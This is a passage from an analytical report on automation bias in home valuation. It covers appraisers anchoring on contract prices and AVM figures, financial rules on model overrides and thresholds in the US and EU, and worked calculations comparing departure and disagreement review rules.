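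A 2009 rule change also helps separate the effects of incentives and anchoring. A new code of conduct restricted pressure on appraisers, but they continued to see the contract price. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little cite a study by Ding and Nakamura, which found that valuations covered by the code became at least 2.1 percentage points more likely to be low. Weakening the incentive therefore had some effect. The effect was small, so anchoring to the contract price may also influence valuations, but so may informal incentives that the code did not cover.

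In these records, appraisers could choose weights to fit the answer even though each appraisal report explains the value with comparable sales and adjustments. A reviewer who must justify a departure from a model's figure in writing could do the same. This is harder if the reviewer has to record the comparable sales and their weights before seeing the model's figure.

### Appraisals compared with AVMs

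*Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, by Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, cites studies in which appraisals were often higher than AVM estimates. Appraisals were higher for 60% of mortgages in Kruger and Maturana's study, and at least 5% higher for 44.9% of properties in Griffin and Maturana's.

AVM errors alone would produce many such gaps. If every appraisal were perfect and the AVM had an unbiased typical error of 8%, about 27% of appraisals would still be at least 5% above the AVM's estimate. The observed 44.9% is well above that, but the AVM may have undervalued some of those houses, because owners often renovate before selling and public records may not show the work. Data that include only completed loans also leave out purchases that collapsed after a low appraisal, which makes appraisals look higher than they were.

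The gap between a contract price and an AVM estimate can nevertheless help to find misconduct. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* (2024), the published version of the study, covers 4.6 million loan applications. Appraisers often use the same past sale as a comparable for several houses, and their descriptions of it should not change. Yet some appraisers described it as smaller or worse when the house they were valuing had a contract price above its AVM estimate. Making a comparable look worse justifies a higher value for the house being valued. The average change was only about four square feet in the earlier version of the study, but nearly a third of the appraisers who reused a comparable significantly understated at least one feature on more than 10% of their appraisals.

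This is stronger evidence of intent than a high appraisal alone, because the researchers compared an appraiser's descriptions of the same property rather than assuming the AVM's value was correct. It also shows how an independent model can help identify files worth checking, even when the human made the error. Borrowers with large loans relative to the value of their homes were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on payments if their appraisals contained inconsistent descriptions.

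Replacing such appraisers with an AVM would not necessarily help a lender. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little tested how well loan-to-value ratios based on appraisals and on AVMs ranked loans by their risk of serious arrears. On a scale from 0 (no ability to rank loans) to 1 (a perfect ranking), the model using appraisals scored 0.6823 and the one using AVMs scored 0.6757. Switching to AVM values only for appraisers who often matched the initial estimate raised the appraisal model's score to just 0.6828. The appraisers' bias and the AVM's noise weakened the rankings about equally. An earlier study by Calem and colleagues found the AVM more informative for home purchases, where appraisers match the known price much more often.

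The size of the gap between an appraisal and the AVM estimate also did not significantly predict which refinancing borrowers would fall behind on payments. A lender that uses such gaps to choose which files to check should therefore judge the checks by how many valuation errors they find, not by arrears, which depend heavily on the borrower as well as the house.

### Zillow's home-buying business

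Brookings' *Governing Automated Valuation Models* (2023) names the housing website Zillow as one of the online platforms that feature AVMs. Zillow also bought homes to resell, but shut that business in 2021. A business of this kind can lose money because house prices fall between purchase and resale, renovation costs more than expected, or managers choose to pay more than the model recommends in order to buy more homes. The closure alone therefore doesn't prove that people trusted a pricing model too much.

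Selection can cause losses even in a steady market with an unbiased model. Suppose a company offers whatever its model says a house is worth, the model's typical error is 8%, and sellers know the true value and accept only offers at or above it. The company then buys only the homes its model overvalues and overpays for them by about 6.4% on average, although the model's average error across all homes is zero.

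A reviewer who recognized the high offers could prevent some of this loss, so in judging automation bias, what staff could do about the model's price matters more than the size of the loss. If staff could lower a price and had evidence that it was too high, but approved it anyway, that would be over-reliance. If managers did not let them lower it, the fault would lie with the managers' rules. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the model's original offers, any estimates staff made before seeing them, the changes staff made or requested, and the resale prices.

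Even with those records, one company's case could show only that review had failed there. Without similar purchases made under another rule, it could not show how often such failures occur or whether a different rule would have prevented this one.

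## What financial rules require: thresholds, recorded overrides and written reasons

Most financial rules on models require a firm to have a procedure but let the firm set the numbers in it. Rules that require a written reason usually require it for changing the model's output, not for accepting it. A few rules also require records that would help an investigator tell over-reliance from bad instructions in a case like Zillow's. The most demanding of these apply to banks' credit ratings rather than to house prices.

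### American rules for home valuations

Since October 1, 2025, American mortgage lenders have had to control the quality of the automated valuation models (AVMs) they use. Six federal agencies wrote the rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024). It applies to lenders that use an AVM to make a credit decision about a loan secured by someone's main home, and to companies that package such loans into securities. Credit decisions include changing an existing loan and cutting a home equity credit line. AVMs matter a good deal for those credit lines because, as Brown and Engler point out, lenders often grant them without an in-person appraisal.

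These firms must adopt policies and controls designed to meet five standards, four of which come directly from the statute. The eCFR's *Quality control standards* lists them as a high level of confidence in the estimates, protection against manipulated data, an effort to avoid conflicts of interest, random sample testing and reviews, and compliance with nondiscrimination laws. None of them sets a maximum forecast standard deviation or a minimum sample size. They also set no deviation threshold, so a lender can require a reason for every change above 5%, or for no changes at all.

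The agencies deliberately left out such details. They received about 50 comments on their proposal, and most commenters wanted flexibility. A minority asked for fixed testing standards or standardized confidence scores, and one thought community banks might prefer simple instructions. The agencies replied that lenders differ too much in size and risk for detailed requirements, which would also go out of date as the technology changed. MISMO has since produced a common confidence score as an industry standard, but it is not legally required.

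One of the rule's two exclusions that affect human review is for AVMs that licensed appraisers consult, because an appraiser must reach a conclusion that can be supported without the model. Yet one commenter told the agencies that some appraisers may use AVMs to gauge a starting point, which is how anchoring begins. An appraiser could then choose or weight comparable sales to reach the AVM's figure, as many have done to reach a contract price.

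The second exclusion covers AVMs used only to check a completed valuation. The agencies reason that the original appraisal determines the home's value and that the check is a separate control. Under a disagreement rule in which an appraiser valued the house first, a lender would use the AVM only for such a check, so it could use a model that doesn't meet the five standards.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, already make a similar comparison when they decide whether to waive an appraisal. The lender submits its own estimate of the home's value for a refinancing, or the contract price for a purchase. The company then tests that figure with its internal models and offers a waiver only if the figure meets its risk thresholds and the loan meets other conditions.

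This is close to a disagreement rule, because the comparison happens whether or not anyone wants to depart from the model. But the submitted figure may not be a blind estimate. If it is a contract price, the buyer and seller may both have looked up the house online. The Federal Register notice gives no numbers for the thresholds. Many commenters said lenders could hardly check the companies' models, partly because the companies treat their data and testing as proprietary.

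### Appraisals, evaluations and loan size

The Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines, which banking regulators adopted in 2010, deal more directly with individual valuations. A licensed or certified appraiser prepares an appraisal, but for some smaller loans a bank can instead use an evaluation, a simpler estimate that it can prepare with an AVM's help. An appendix describes how a bank should select, use and validate these models. Under the guidelines, a bank that runs several models on the same house should have a policy for choosing the most reliable result rather than the highest.

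Under the guidelines, a bank reviews each appraisal or evaluation before making its final credit decision. Under 2024 guidance on disputed valuations from the FDIC and other agencies, a bank can respond to a deficiency by ordering a second appraisal or evaluation. It does so because someone has found a problem, such as an error or omission that affects the value. A gap between two figures may help a reviewer find the problem, but the guidelines do not specify how large a gap must be before the bank has to act.

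The banking agencies set the threshold by loan size, exempting residential loans of up to $400,000 from their appraisal requirement. If no other exemption applies, a loan for 90% of the illustrative house's $487,350 valuation, or about $439,000, requires an appraisal, while a loan for 80%, or about $390,000, requires only an evaluation. The smaller loan leaves the bank better protected if the house is worth less than expected, but if the model has missed the fire damage, the valuation error is the same for both loans.

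According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026), the American Bankers Association and two other groups asked regulators in August 2026 to raise this limit to $625,000 and index it annually. Both loans on the illustrative house would then be exempt. The groups also asked regulators to let banks use automated tools as their primary review of collateral without first getting permission. If a bank used an AVM to prepare an evaluation and a similar model to review it, the two values could match because both models used the same wrong data.

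The groups were responding to a March 2026 executive order. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order directs regulators to modernize appraisal rules, for example by expanding alternative valuation models and cutting unnecessary appraisals for low-risk loans. The order's wording, as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026), is weaker and tells agencies to "consider" such changes where appropriate and lawful. The order did not itself rewrite the 2010 guidelines, and the banking groups were still asking for revisions in August.

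Brown and Engler report that HouseCanary, a company that sells AVMs, estimated that an AVM alone could appropriately value only 40% of homes.

### American guidance on bank models

In 2011, American bank regulators issued SR 11-7, guidance that covered overrides for the next 15 years. They advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. They treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, as a possible sign that the model needed work, but did not define a high rate. This was a mild departure rule, since it applied only when someone ignored, altered or reversed the model's output.

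On April 17, 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not mention overrides. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Banks can still record and study overrides, but this is no longer part of the general guidance on models.

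The new guidance focuses on whether a model works. A bank should compare the model's output with real outcomes, which for an AVM would usually be sale prices. If the bank finds material errors, or persistent deviations beyond performance thresholds it has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. This comparison can reveal a bad model even if every reviewer has accepted its figures, but it is less likely to catch a single bad valuation, such as the one for the burned house.

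The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by objective experts with enough independence and influence to get changes made. These experts review the model itself, whereas a property reviewer checks one of its valuations. The guidance's closest equivalent to a written justification applies to models that a bank buys and customizes, where sound practice is to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. That would cover a bank's changes to an AVM to suit its own market, but not a reviewer's change to the value of one house.

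Simple arithmetic and fixed rules fall outside the guidance's definition of a model. An AVM that estimates values statistically would count as a model, but software that flags any change above 5% would not. So a bank following the guidance would test the AVM but might never test whether the 5% threshold was useful. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, although the agencies expect banks to govern them in other ways. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

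None of this guidance is binding. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. In September 2026, they proposed guidance on outside suppliers, including the vendors from whom many lenders get their AVMs. That proposal, described in National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance*, also contains no enforceable standards.

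### Overrides of banks' credit ratings

The most detailed rules on overrides concern borrowers rather than houses. With its regulator's permission, a bank can use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and these estimates help determine how much capital it must hold. If a model gives a company a good rating but a credit officer knows that the company's largest customer is about to leave, the officer can change the rating. The capital rules then require the bank to track the change.

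The international standard, set by the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors and central banks, requires a bank to name the people who can approve overrides of a model's rating, identify each override, and track the performance of overridden ratings separately. In the European Union, Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation gives these requirements legal force. A bank must document when people may override the model's inputs or outputs, and record each override and who was responsible. It must then analyze how the affected loans performed, both overall and for each person responsible.

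The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for EU banking supervisors, added more detail in its 2017 guidelines on estimating default risk. Under these guidelines, a bank should record the size of each override and the reason for it, if possible chosen from a list drawn up in advance. It should also set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and take action if overrides exceed it. The EBA does not set that rate, so one bank could choose 10% and another 30%, and both could comply.

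This rule has no minimum threshold, so changing a rating by even one grade creates a record. The guidelines also tell banks to limit how far an override can lower the model's estimate of risk, but not how far it can raise it. This makes sense for a rule meant to ensure that banks hold enough capital, because an officer who wants a loan approved may have a reason to understate its risk. The limit also makes it harder to correct a model that overstates risk than one that understates it.

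Analyzing overrides by person could reveal an officer whose changes usually make ratings worse, or one who regularly catches the model's errors. But it would expose only officers whose overrides go wrong, not those who wrongly accept the model's rating, an imbalance that resembles the extra penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. A bank could reduce this imbalance by analyzing accepted ratings by person too.

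Article 174 of the same regulation has a broader requirement, which covers ratings that reviewers accept as well as those they change. People must review the model's ratings to find and limit its errors, and must consider relevant information the model lacks. The bank must also document how it combines their judgment with the model's results. A bank could meet the requirement by having officers rate some borrowers before seeing the model's rating, but the regulation does not require this. Without such blind ratings, the bank cannot tell how often its officers first disagreed with the model and then gave in.

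### European rules for property values

The EBA's 2020 *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* make an independent, qualified valuer responsible for valuing the property that secures a new loan. The valuer normally visits the property, but can value a home without a visit if the market is well developed. The valuer can use a statistical model for support but remains responsible for the result.

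The guidelines also set conditions for the model. It must be specific to the type of property and its location, use enough good recent data, and be tested regularly against actual sale prices. The bank must set its own criteria for using the model, based on the model's track record and uncertainty. The EBA does not specify an acceptable error or a gap between model and valuer that requires an explanation, so the guidelines are neither a departure rule nor a disagreement rule. If a model values the illustrative house at $487,350, a valuer who agrees and a valuer who prefers $450,000 are equally responsible for their figures.

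The rules include one fixed limit that may help with anchoring. After the same valuer has valued a property twice in a row, the bank should switch to another valuer. The new valuer has no earlier figure of their own to defend, but can still anchor on the previous valuer's figure if it is in the file.

The Capital Requirements Regulation gives models a larger role after the bank has made the loan, when it can use statistical methods to monitor property values and identify properties that need a new valuation. The regulation also requires a valuer to review the property at least every three years if the loan exceeds €3 million or 5% of the bank's own funds. Like the American limit of $400,000, this requirement depends on the size of the loan, so a large disagreement over a small loan does not trigger it.

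### Prices supplied to investment funds

American mutual funds often buy prices from outside services, especially for bonds and other assets that rarely trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rule 2a-5 in 2020 to govern how funds value investments without a readily available market price. The fund's board can value these investments itself or assign the task to a valuation designee, usually the firm that manages the fund. Whoever does it must have a process for approving and monitoring pricing services, and for challenging their prices when appropriate.

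In a price challenge, the fund asks the pricing service to reconsider a price and usually supplies evidence, such as a recent trade or another service's quote. The SEC first proposed that funds set criteria for when they would normally challenge a price, such as objective thresholds. The final rule requires only a process for making challenges as appropriate, so a fund can choose a 2% threshold, a 5% threshold or case-by-case judgment.

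A fund that chooses to make staff explain in writing whenever they want to replace the service's price has a departure rule. A fund that chooses to compare every price automatically with one from a second service, and to investigate large gaps, has something closer to a disagreement rule. The comparison won't reveal much unless the second price is independent.

### Published tolerances

The SEC sets a numerical threshold for some money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and try to keep their share price at $1.00. Such a fund can value its assets by amortized cost, which starts from the purchase price and adjusts it steadily toward the amount due at maturity. Under SEC rule 2a-7, the fund must also calculate what its shares would be worth at market prices. If the two values differ by more than half of 1%, or half a cent on a $1.00 share, the fund's board must promptly consider what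 to do.

This is the clearest published example of a rule that depends on disagreement between two figures. The fund must calculate both, and a gap goes to the board even if no one on the staff wanted to change the share price. But the market value isn't a blind human estimate, and amortized cost is an accounting formula rather than a predictive model. The tolerance of half of 1% also suits short-term debt, whose value rarely changes much. On the illustrative house, it would be about $2,400, a small fraction of the model's typical error.

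Regulation Z, a set of American consumer credit rules, includes price thresholds for houses that are resold quickly. For some higher-priced mortgages, the lender must obtain a second appraisal if the seller bought the house within the past 90 days and the new price is more than 10% higher. If the seller bought it 91 to 180 days ago, the threshold is 20%. Several types of loan are exempt.

Suppose a seller bought the illustrative house for $430,000 two months ago and has now agreed to sell it for $487,350. The price has risen by 13.3%, so a lender making a covered loan must get two appraisals from different appraisers. One of the appraisers must analyze why the price rose, including any changes in the market and any improvements to the house. If the seller had owned the house for four months, the same increase would not require a second appraisal.

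The resale rule compares two transaction prices, so it is neither a departure rule nor a disagreement rule. Like a disagreement rule, it has the advantage that the appraiser cannot avoid the extra work by choosing a value closer to someone else's, because both prices exist before the appraiser starts. But both appraisers may know the $487,350 contract price, and the second may also anchor on it.

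### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws to name automation bias. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

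Reviewers can have the right to disregard an output and still find it hard to do so. For example, a lender could let reviewers override a credit score but require two pages of explanation each time. Article 14 does not expressly forbid this, although a regulator might argue that the burden makes the oversight ineffective. The article also doesn't generally require a blind estimate or a second reviewer. It requires separate checks by at least two people only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces.

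The Act lists two main financial uses as high-risk. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, except in systems that detect financial fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Under the Act's introductory text, systems used to calculate banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. Article 14 may therefore apply to a model that scores a mortgage applicant, but not to one used only to calculate the capital held against the loan.

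An AVM that only estimates house prices is not on the list, because it assesses a property rather than a person's creditworthiness. The position is less clear if a lender uses the AVM's figure in a system that also scores the applicant. A score based partly on the $487,350 valuation could make the valuation part of a high-risk system.

The Act also exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they do not materially influence decisions. One example is a system that detects departures from earlier patterns of human decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals, so it is unlikely to cover ordinary credit-scoring systems.

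The requirements for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments made that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, so lenders' credit-scoring systems do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

The table compares the main rules by what sets off the duty and who chooses the number.

| Rule | Who must act | What sets off the duty | Number | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
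| US AVM quality rule | Mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage securities | Using an AVM for a covered decision | Left to the firm | Neither |
| US appraisal guidelines | Banks and credit unions | A deficiency in a valuation | No deviation threshold | Neither |
| US model guidance, 2026 (non-binding) | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Model errors outside set limits | Left to the bank | Neither |
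| Basel and EU rating rules | Banks using their own rating models | Any override | Maximum override rate left to the bank | Departure |
| EBA collateral guidelines | EU lenders | Using a statistical model to value property | Left to the lender | Neither |
| SEC rule 2a-5 | Fund boards or their designees | A price that the fund's process marks for challenge | Left to the fund | Depends on the fund's process |
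| SEC rule 2a-7 | Boards of some money market funds | A gap between amortized cost and market value | 0.5% | Closest to disagreement |
| Regulation Z resale rule | Lenders making some higher-priced mortgages | A large price rise within 180 days | 10% or 20% | Neither |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Supplying such a system | None | Neither |

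## What a deviation threshold catches: a calculation

Financial rules mostly leave firms to choose their own deviation thresholds. A tighter threshold catches more errors but creates more work. Which two figures a firm compares often matters more than whether it sets the threshold at 10% or 20%.

### The same threshold under two rules

Suppose the errors in the model's valuations and in a reviewer's blind estimates are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations of 8% and 6% respectively. The variance of the gap between the model's valuation and the reviewer's estimate is then 8² + 6² = 100, so the gap has a standard deviation of 10%.

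A disagreement rule with a 10% threshold flags a file when the gap is more than one standard deviation from zero, which happens on about 32% of ordinary files. These are all false alarms, because neither figure contains more than its usual error. Now suppose the model's figure is a further 25% too high because it doesn't account for a fire. The gap then averages 25%, still with a standard deviation of 10%, so the rule flags about 93% of such files.

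Under a departure rule, the reviewer sees the model's figure first. Suppose this reviewer moves 40% of the way from that figure to their own estimate, giving the model a weight of 0.6. Every gap between the final figure and the model's then shrinks to 40% of its former size. When the model does not account for the fire, the gap averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 4%, and exceeds the 10% threshold half the time.

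| Threshold | Disagreement rule, ordinary files | Disagreement rule, extra 25% error | Departure rule, ordinary files | Departure rule, extra 25% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 93% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 15% | 13% | 84% | 0.02% | 11% |
| 20% | 5% | 69% | Almost never | 0.6% |

Lowering the threshold would fix the departure rule only if every reviewer gave the model the same weight and the lender knew that weight. With a weight of 0.6, for example, a 6% departure threshold flags exactly the same files as a 15% disagreement threshold. In practice, weights vary between reviewers, and the lender doesn't know them without blind estimates. At the best weight for these error sizes, 0.36, a 15% departure rule catches 56% of the large errors. At a weight of 0.8, it catches fewer than one in a million of them. A reviewer who copies the model never triggers the rule, whatever the threshold.

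A departure rule is therefore weakest where automation bias is strongest, because it measures only the disagreement that the bias has left behind.

The 11% figure is too pessimistic for obvious damage. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues gave the AI less weight when its estimate was worse than theirs, and a reviewer who has noticed fire damage may ignore the model altogether. Both rules would then flag the same files.

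Whether a threshold catches an error also depends on which figure the gap is divided by. The burned house is worth $390,000 and the model's figure is $487,350, so the gap is 25% of the true value but only 19.98% of the model's figure. A 20% threshold measured from the model's figure would narrowly miss the error, even if the blind estimate were exactly right. Kruger and Maturana (2017), in *Collateral Misreporting in the RMBS Market*, divide by the average of the two figures, which gives 22%. They point out that dividing by the model's figure makes the average gap positive even when neither valuation is biased.

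### Ten thousand files

The percentages don't show how many alarms are false. Suppose 200 of a lender's 10,000 files contain the extra 25% error, and the lender compares every model figure with a blind estimate.

| Threshold | Alarms | Real errors caught | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 3,300 | 187 | 13 |
| 15% | About 1,480 | 168 | 32 |
| 20% | About 580 | 138 | 62 |

At 15%, only about one alarm in nine flags an actual error. The 15% departure rule would raise 23 alarms, and 21 of them would flag actual errors. A lender that judged rules by the share of their alarms that were correct would much prefer the departure rule, even though it misses 179 of the 200 errors.

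If a second valuation costs $400 (an invented price), tightening the threshold from 20% to 15% costs about $12,000 for each additional error caught, and tightening it from 15% to 10% costs about $40,000. The blind estimates may cost more than the second valuations, because the lender needs one for all 10,000 files. At $100 each they would cost $1 million, compared with about $590,000 for second valuations at the 15% threshold. The extra cost is much smaller if a reviewer would study the house anyway and only has to write down a value before seeing the model's.

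A lender worried only about overvaluation can ignore gaps where the model's figure is lower. At a 15% threshold, this halves the false alarms to about 650 and still catches all 168 errors. It does not help homeowners whose houses the model undervalues, some of whom will lose a loan.

People who have dealt with many false alarms tend to take the next one less seriously. A little of this alarm fatigue would be enough to cancel the benefit of a tighter threshold. If the extra work at 15% made second valuers miss more than about 18% of the real errors sent to them, the lender would catch fewer errors than it would at 20% with their full attention.

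The assumed 2% rate of large errors may be too high. Outside firms check samples of the loans that Fannie Mae buys, and Fannie Mae (2025) lists the results. From 2015 to mid-2024, the firms reviewed 999 loans each quarter and found zero to three per quarter with an unsupported appraisal. The total was 42, or about one loan in 900. If large model errors were that rare, only about one in 140 alarms at the 15% threshold would come from a file with a large error.

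But that count may be low because the second opinions were not blind. An appraisal counted as unsupported if another appraiser's field review valued the property below 90% of the original figure, or if the firm couldn't obtain a field review. If two valuations were independent and had typical errors of 6%, the second would fall below 90% of the first about 11% of the time. The observed rate of 0.1% suggests that field reviewers stayed close to the appraisal they were checking, that appraisers are far more consistent than the example assumes, or that many of the loans never had a field review.

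### A disagreement rule for essays

ETS, which runs the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, developed a disagreement rule for marking essays. As Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe it, software called e-rater and one human reader each score every essay. The human's score stands unless the two scores differ too much, in which case a second person reads the essay and the test uses the average of the two human scores.

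The software's score never enters the result. ETS says the second reader can find out whether the first reader was tired, or whether something about the essay misled the software. A lender could copy this by having a second valuer value the property without seeing either earlier figure.

*A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014) found that the need for second readings rose by 5% to 8% when researchers deliberately biased the software, as if they had trained it on weaker writers.

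Similarly, if the model in the example began to overvalue every house by 5%, the share of ordinary files that trigger the 15% threshold would rise from 13% to 18%. The average gap would reveal the problem sooner. Over 400 files, chance would typically move that average by only half a percentage point, so a 5-point change would be easy to see. A departure rule gives a weaker signal, because reviewers who follow the model would raise their valuations too.

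### How wide the gaps are in practice

Lenders commonly use AVMs to screen appraisals and decide whether to do further valuation work, according to the consultancy Analysis Group. The gaps between appraisals and AVM values may be much wider than those in the example. Kruger and Maturana compared the two for 5.93 million American home loans made between 2001 and 2007 and found that the gap had a standard deviation of 23.2%.

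With that spread, a 15% threshold would flag more than half of ordinary files. Raising it to 35% would cut false alarms back to about 13%, but it would catch only about a third of the 25% errors. Those loans date from years when appraisers often inflated values, and AVMs have changed since. A lender should therefore measure its own gaps before it chooses a threshold.

The appraisals were also 4.7% higher than the AVM values on average. Gordon had warned lenders to expect the model's values to be slightly below appraisals. A lender that knows its usual gap can measure deviations from that gap rather than from zero, but if inflated appraisals cause the gap, this would hide the inflation.

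In the market for mortgage-backed securities, the rating agencies KBRA and Fitch generally want a second valuation to be within a flat 10% of the original appraisal, according to Valligent's *Avoid the 10% Valuation Misalignment that Stalls RMBS Trades* (2026). Valligent sells such valuations, so it has a commercial interest in the requirement. If both valuers worked independently with typical errors of 6%, about 24% of ordinary houses would fail the test. A valuer who knew the original figure could easily pass it.

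Large model errors may also be more common than a bell curve implies. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, tested a machine-learning model on apartment sales in Oslo. The model's valuations were within 10% of the sale price for 71.0% of sales and within 20% for 93.8%. A bell curve fitted to the 71.0% figure would put 96.6% of sales within 20%, so errors above 20% were nearly twice as common as the curve implies.

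### Flat and scaled thresholds

A model can be much less accurate for some houses than for others. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines property tax assessments in Cook County, which includes Chicago. In one area's 2019 reassessment, the average error ranged from about 15% in the most accurate neighborhood price tier to 23% in the least accurate. If those errors followed a bell curve and each valuation were compared with a blind estimate with a 6% error, the difference would exceed a 15% threshold on about 45% of ordinary files in the most accurate tier and 61% in the least accurate.

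A scaled threshold allows a wider gap where the model's stated error is larger. Suppose the model values equal numbers of two kinds of house, with a typical error of 4% on the easy ones and 15% on the hard ones. The blind estimate's error is 6% for both, so the gaps have standard deviations of about 7.2% and 16.2%. A threshold of 1.5 standard deviations allows a gap of 10.8% on the easy houses and 24.2% on the hard ones. A flat threshold of about 18% produces the same total number of false alarms.

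| | Flat, about 18% | Scaled, 1.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, easy houses | 1% | 13% |
| False alarms, hard houses | 26% | 13% |
| Extra 25% errors caught, easy houses | 82% | 98% |
| Extra 25% errors caught, hard houses | 66% | 52% |

Averaged over both kinds of house, the two thresholds catch about the same share of large errors (74% for the flat one and 75% for the scaled one). Scaling spreads the false alarms evenly, so owners of unusual houses face fewer needless delays, but it also lets through more large errors on those houses, which is a drawback if anyone is inflating values. Kruger and Maturana found that appraisals exceeded AVM values by more when the AVM's estimates were less certain, and those are the cases where a scaled threshold is loosest.

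A scaled threshold also needs a ceiling. Freddie Mac's *Disclosure of HVE Valuation Data Through the LPA Feedback Certificate* lists confidence bands in which "low" extends to a forecast standard deviation of 40%. At that level, a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations would allow a gap of about 61%. CMG Home Loans' *Loan Amounts up to $500K* limits an AVM's stated error to 20%. If the first AVM exceeds that limit, the lender tries a second AVM, then a manual review, and finally a full appraisal. Even at 20%, the scaled threshold would be about 31% and would catch only 38% of the extra errors of 25%.

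CMG's rule compares no figures, so, like the proposal to withhold uncertain valuations, it would do nothing about the burned house.

Scaling also requires that lenders receive a stated error they can trust. MISMO (2025) quotes an industry participant who thinks the forecast standard deviation has been used less because it is complex, and who suggests using the new common confidence score instead. To set a threshold with the score, a lender would still have to know what percentage error each score implies.

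Hjort and colleagues tested conformal prediction, which doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve. The method sorts the model's errors on past sales by size and finds the size that, say, 90% of them stay within. A range extending that far above and below each new figure should contain about 90% of sale prices, as long as new sales resemble the old ones. A lender could apply this to past gaps between blind estimates and model figures, and choose the threshold that 10% of them exceeded.

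The 90% is an average, so the figure may be 97% in one district and 80% in another. In the Oslo data, which covered 26,362 sales, ranges of a fixed width in kroner were the least even across districts, though using errors from nearby sales improved them. Ranges proportional to the model's figure were the narrowest, typically about 32% of the price from end to end. A flat percentage is therefore a better starting point than a flat sum of money. A model that estimated upper and lower limits separately for each apartment gave the most even results across districts. Hjort and colleagues divided the sales at random rather than by date, so their results do not show how well a threshold set in one year works after the market changes.

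### Figures just inside the threshold

If crossing a threshold takes a fixed amount of effort, some reviewers will stop just short of it, as in the earlier example, where a rule requires a written reason for departures of more than 5%.

Suppose that writing the reason bothers reviewers as much as signing a figure 4 points away from the one they prefer. Reviewers who would have departed from the model's value by between 5% and 9% then depart by only 5%, which avoids the need to write a reason. For reviewers who give the model a weight of 0.6, this reduces the share of ordinary files that trigger the rule from 21% to 2%, and the share of files with the extra 25% error from 89% to 60%. The reviewers who stop at 5% also sign values closer to the model's mistaken one than they wanted to.

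American mortgage records show this kind of bunching at another threshold. Lenders often set their terms by the loan-to-value ratio, with 80% a common limit, so a borrower who wants $80,000 may need an appraisal of $100,000. Kruger and Maturana found that 45% of refinancing loans had a ratio exactly on a multiple of five. Borrowers can produce that pattern without inflated appraisals, by choosing the loan after they know the value. But appraisals at those ratios were also 1.6 points higher, relative to the AVM, than appraisals at other ratios, which the choice of loan would not easily explain. The difference is small enough that borrowers' choices and inflated appraisals probably each account for some of the loans.

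A lender can look for bunching in its own records by counting how many signed values differ from the model's by 4% to 5% and how many differ by 5% to 6%. A sharp drop from the first count to the second suggests that the rule is changing values. Requiring longer explanations for larger differences would remove the sudden increase in work at the threshold, though it would still discourage disagreement. Keeping the threshold secret would work only until reviewers noticed which files came back to them.

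Bunching is harder under a disagreement rule, because the reviewer must record a value before knowing where the threshold lies. A reviewer who has looked up a similar estimate online can still aim for the threshold.

### When both estimates use the same bad data

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025) describes how scattered American property records introduce mistakes that end up in valuations unless the appraiser catches them. If a tax record overstates a house's floor area, the model and the reviewer may both use the wrong area.

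Suppose the record makes both figures 25% too high. The gap between them is the same as on an ordinary file, so the 15% threshold flags 13% of files in either case. If the reviewer's estimate includes only half of the error, the threshold flags about 40%. If half of the lender's 200 bad files had errors from shared records that affected both figures equally, the rule would catch about 98 errors instead of 168.

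The rule looks better than it is when the model and the reviewer share smaller errors. If their ordinary errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap's standard deviation falls to 7.2%. The 15% threshold then flags only 4% of ordinary files and catches 92% of the extra errors that the model alone makes. A lender would see few false alarms and close agreement, but could not tell from the gaps that the two valuations relied on the same records. To find out, the lender would need new information, such as a fresh measurement of the house or a later sale price.

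### Random checks of accepted files

The lender can estimate how many errors a rule misses by checking a random sample of the files that the rule didn't flag. Under the 15% departure rule, about 1.8% of those files would contain the extra 25% error, so a sample of 500 would include about nine. Under the 15% disagreement rule, the share would be 0.4%, or about two files in 500. Finding no such errors in the sample would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, so 500 checks can reveal a very poor rule but can't prove that a rule is good.

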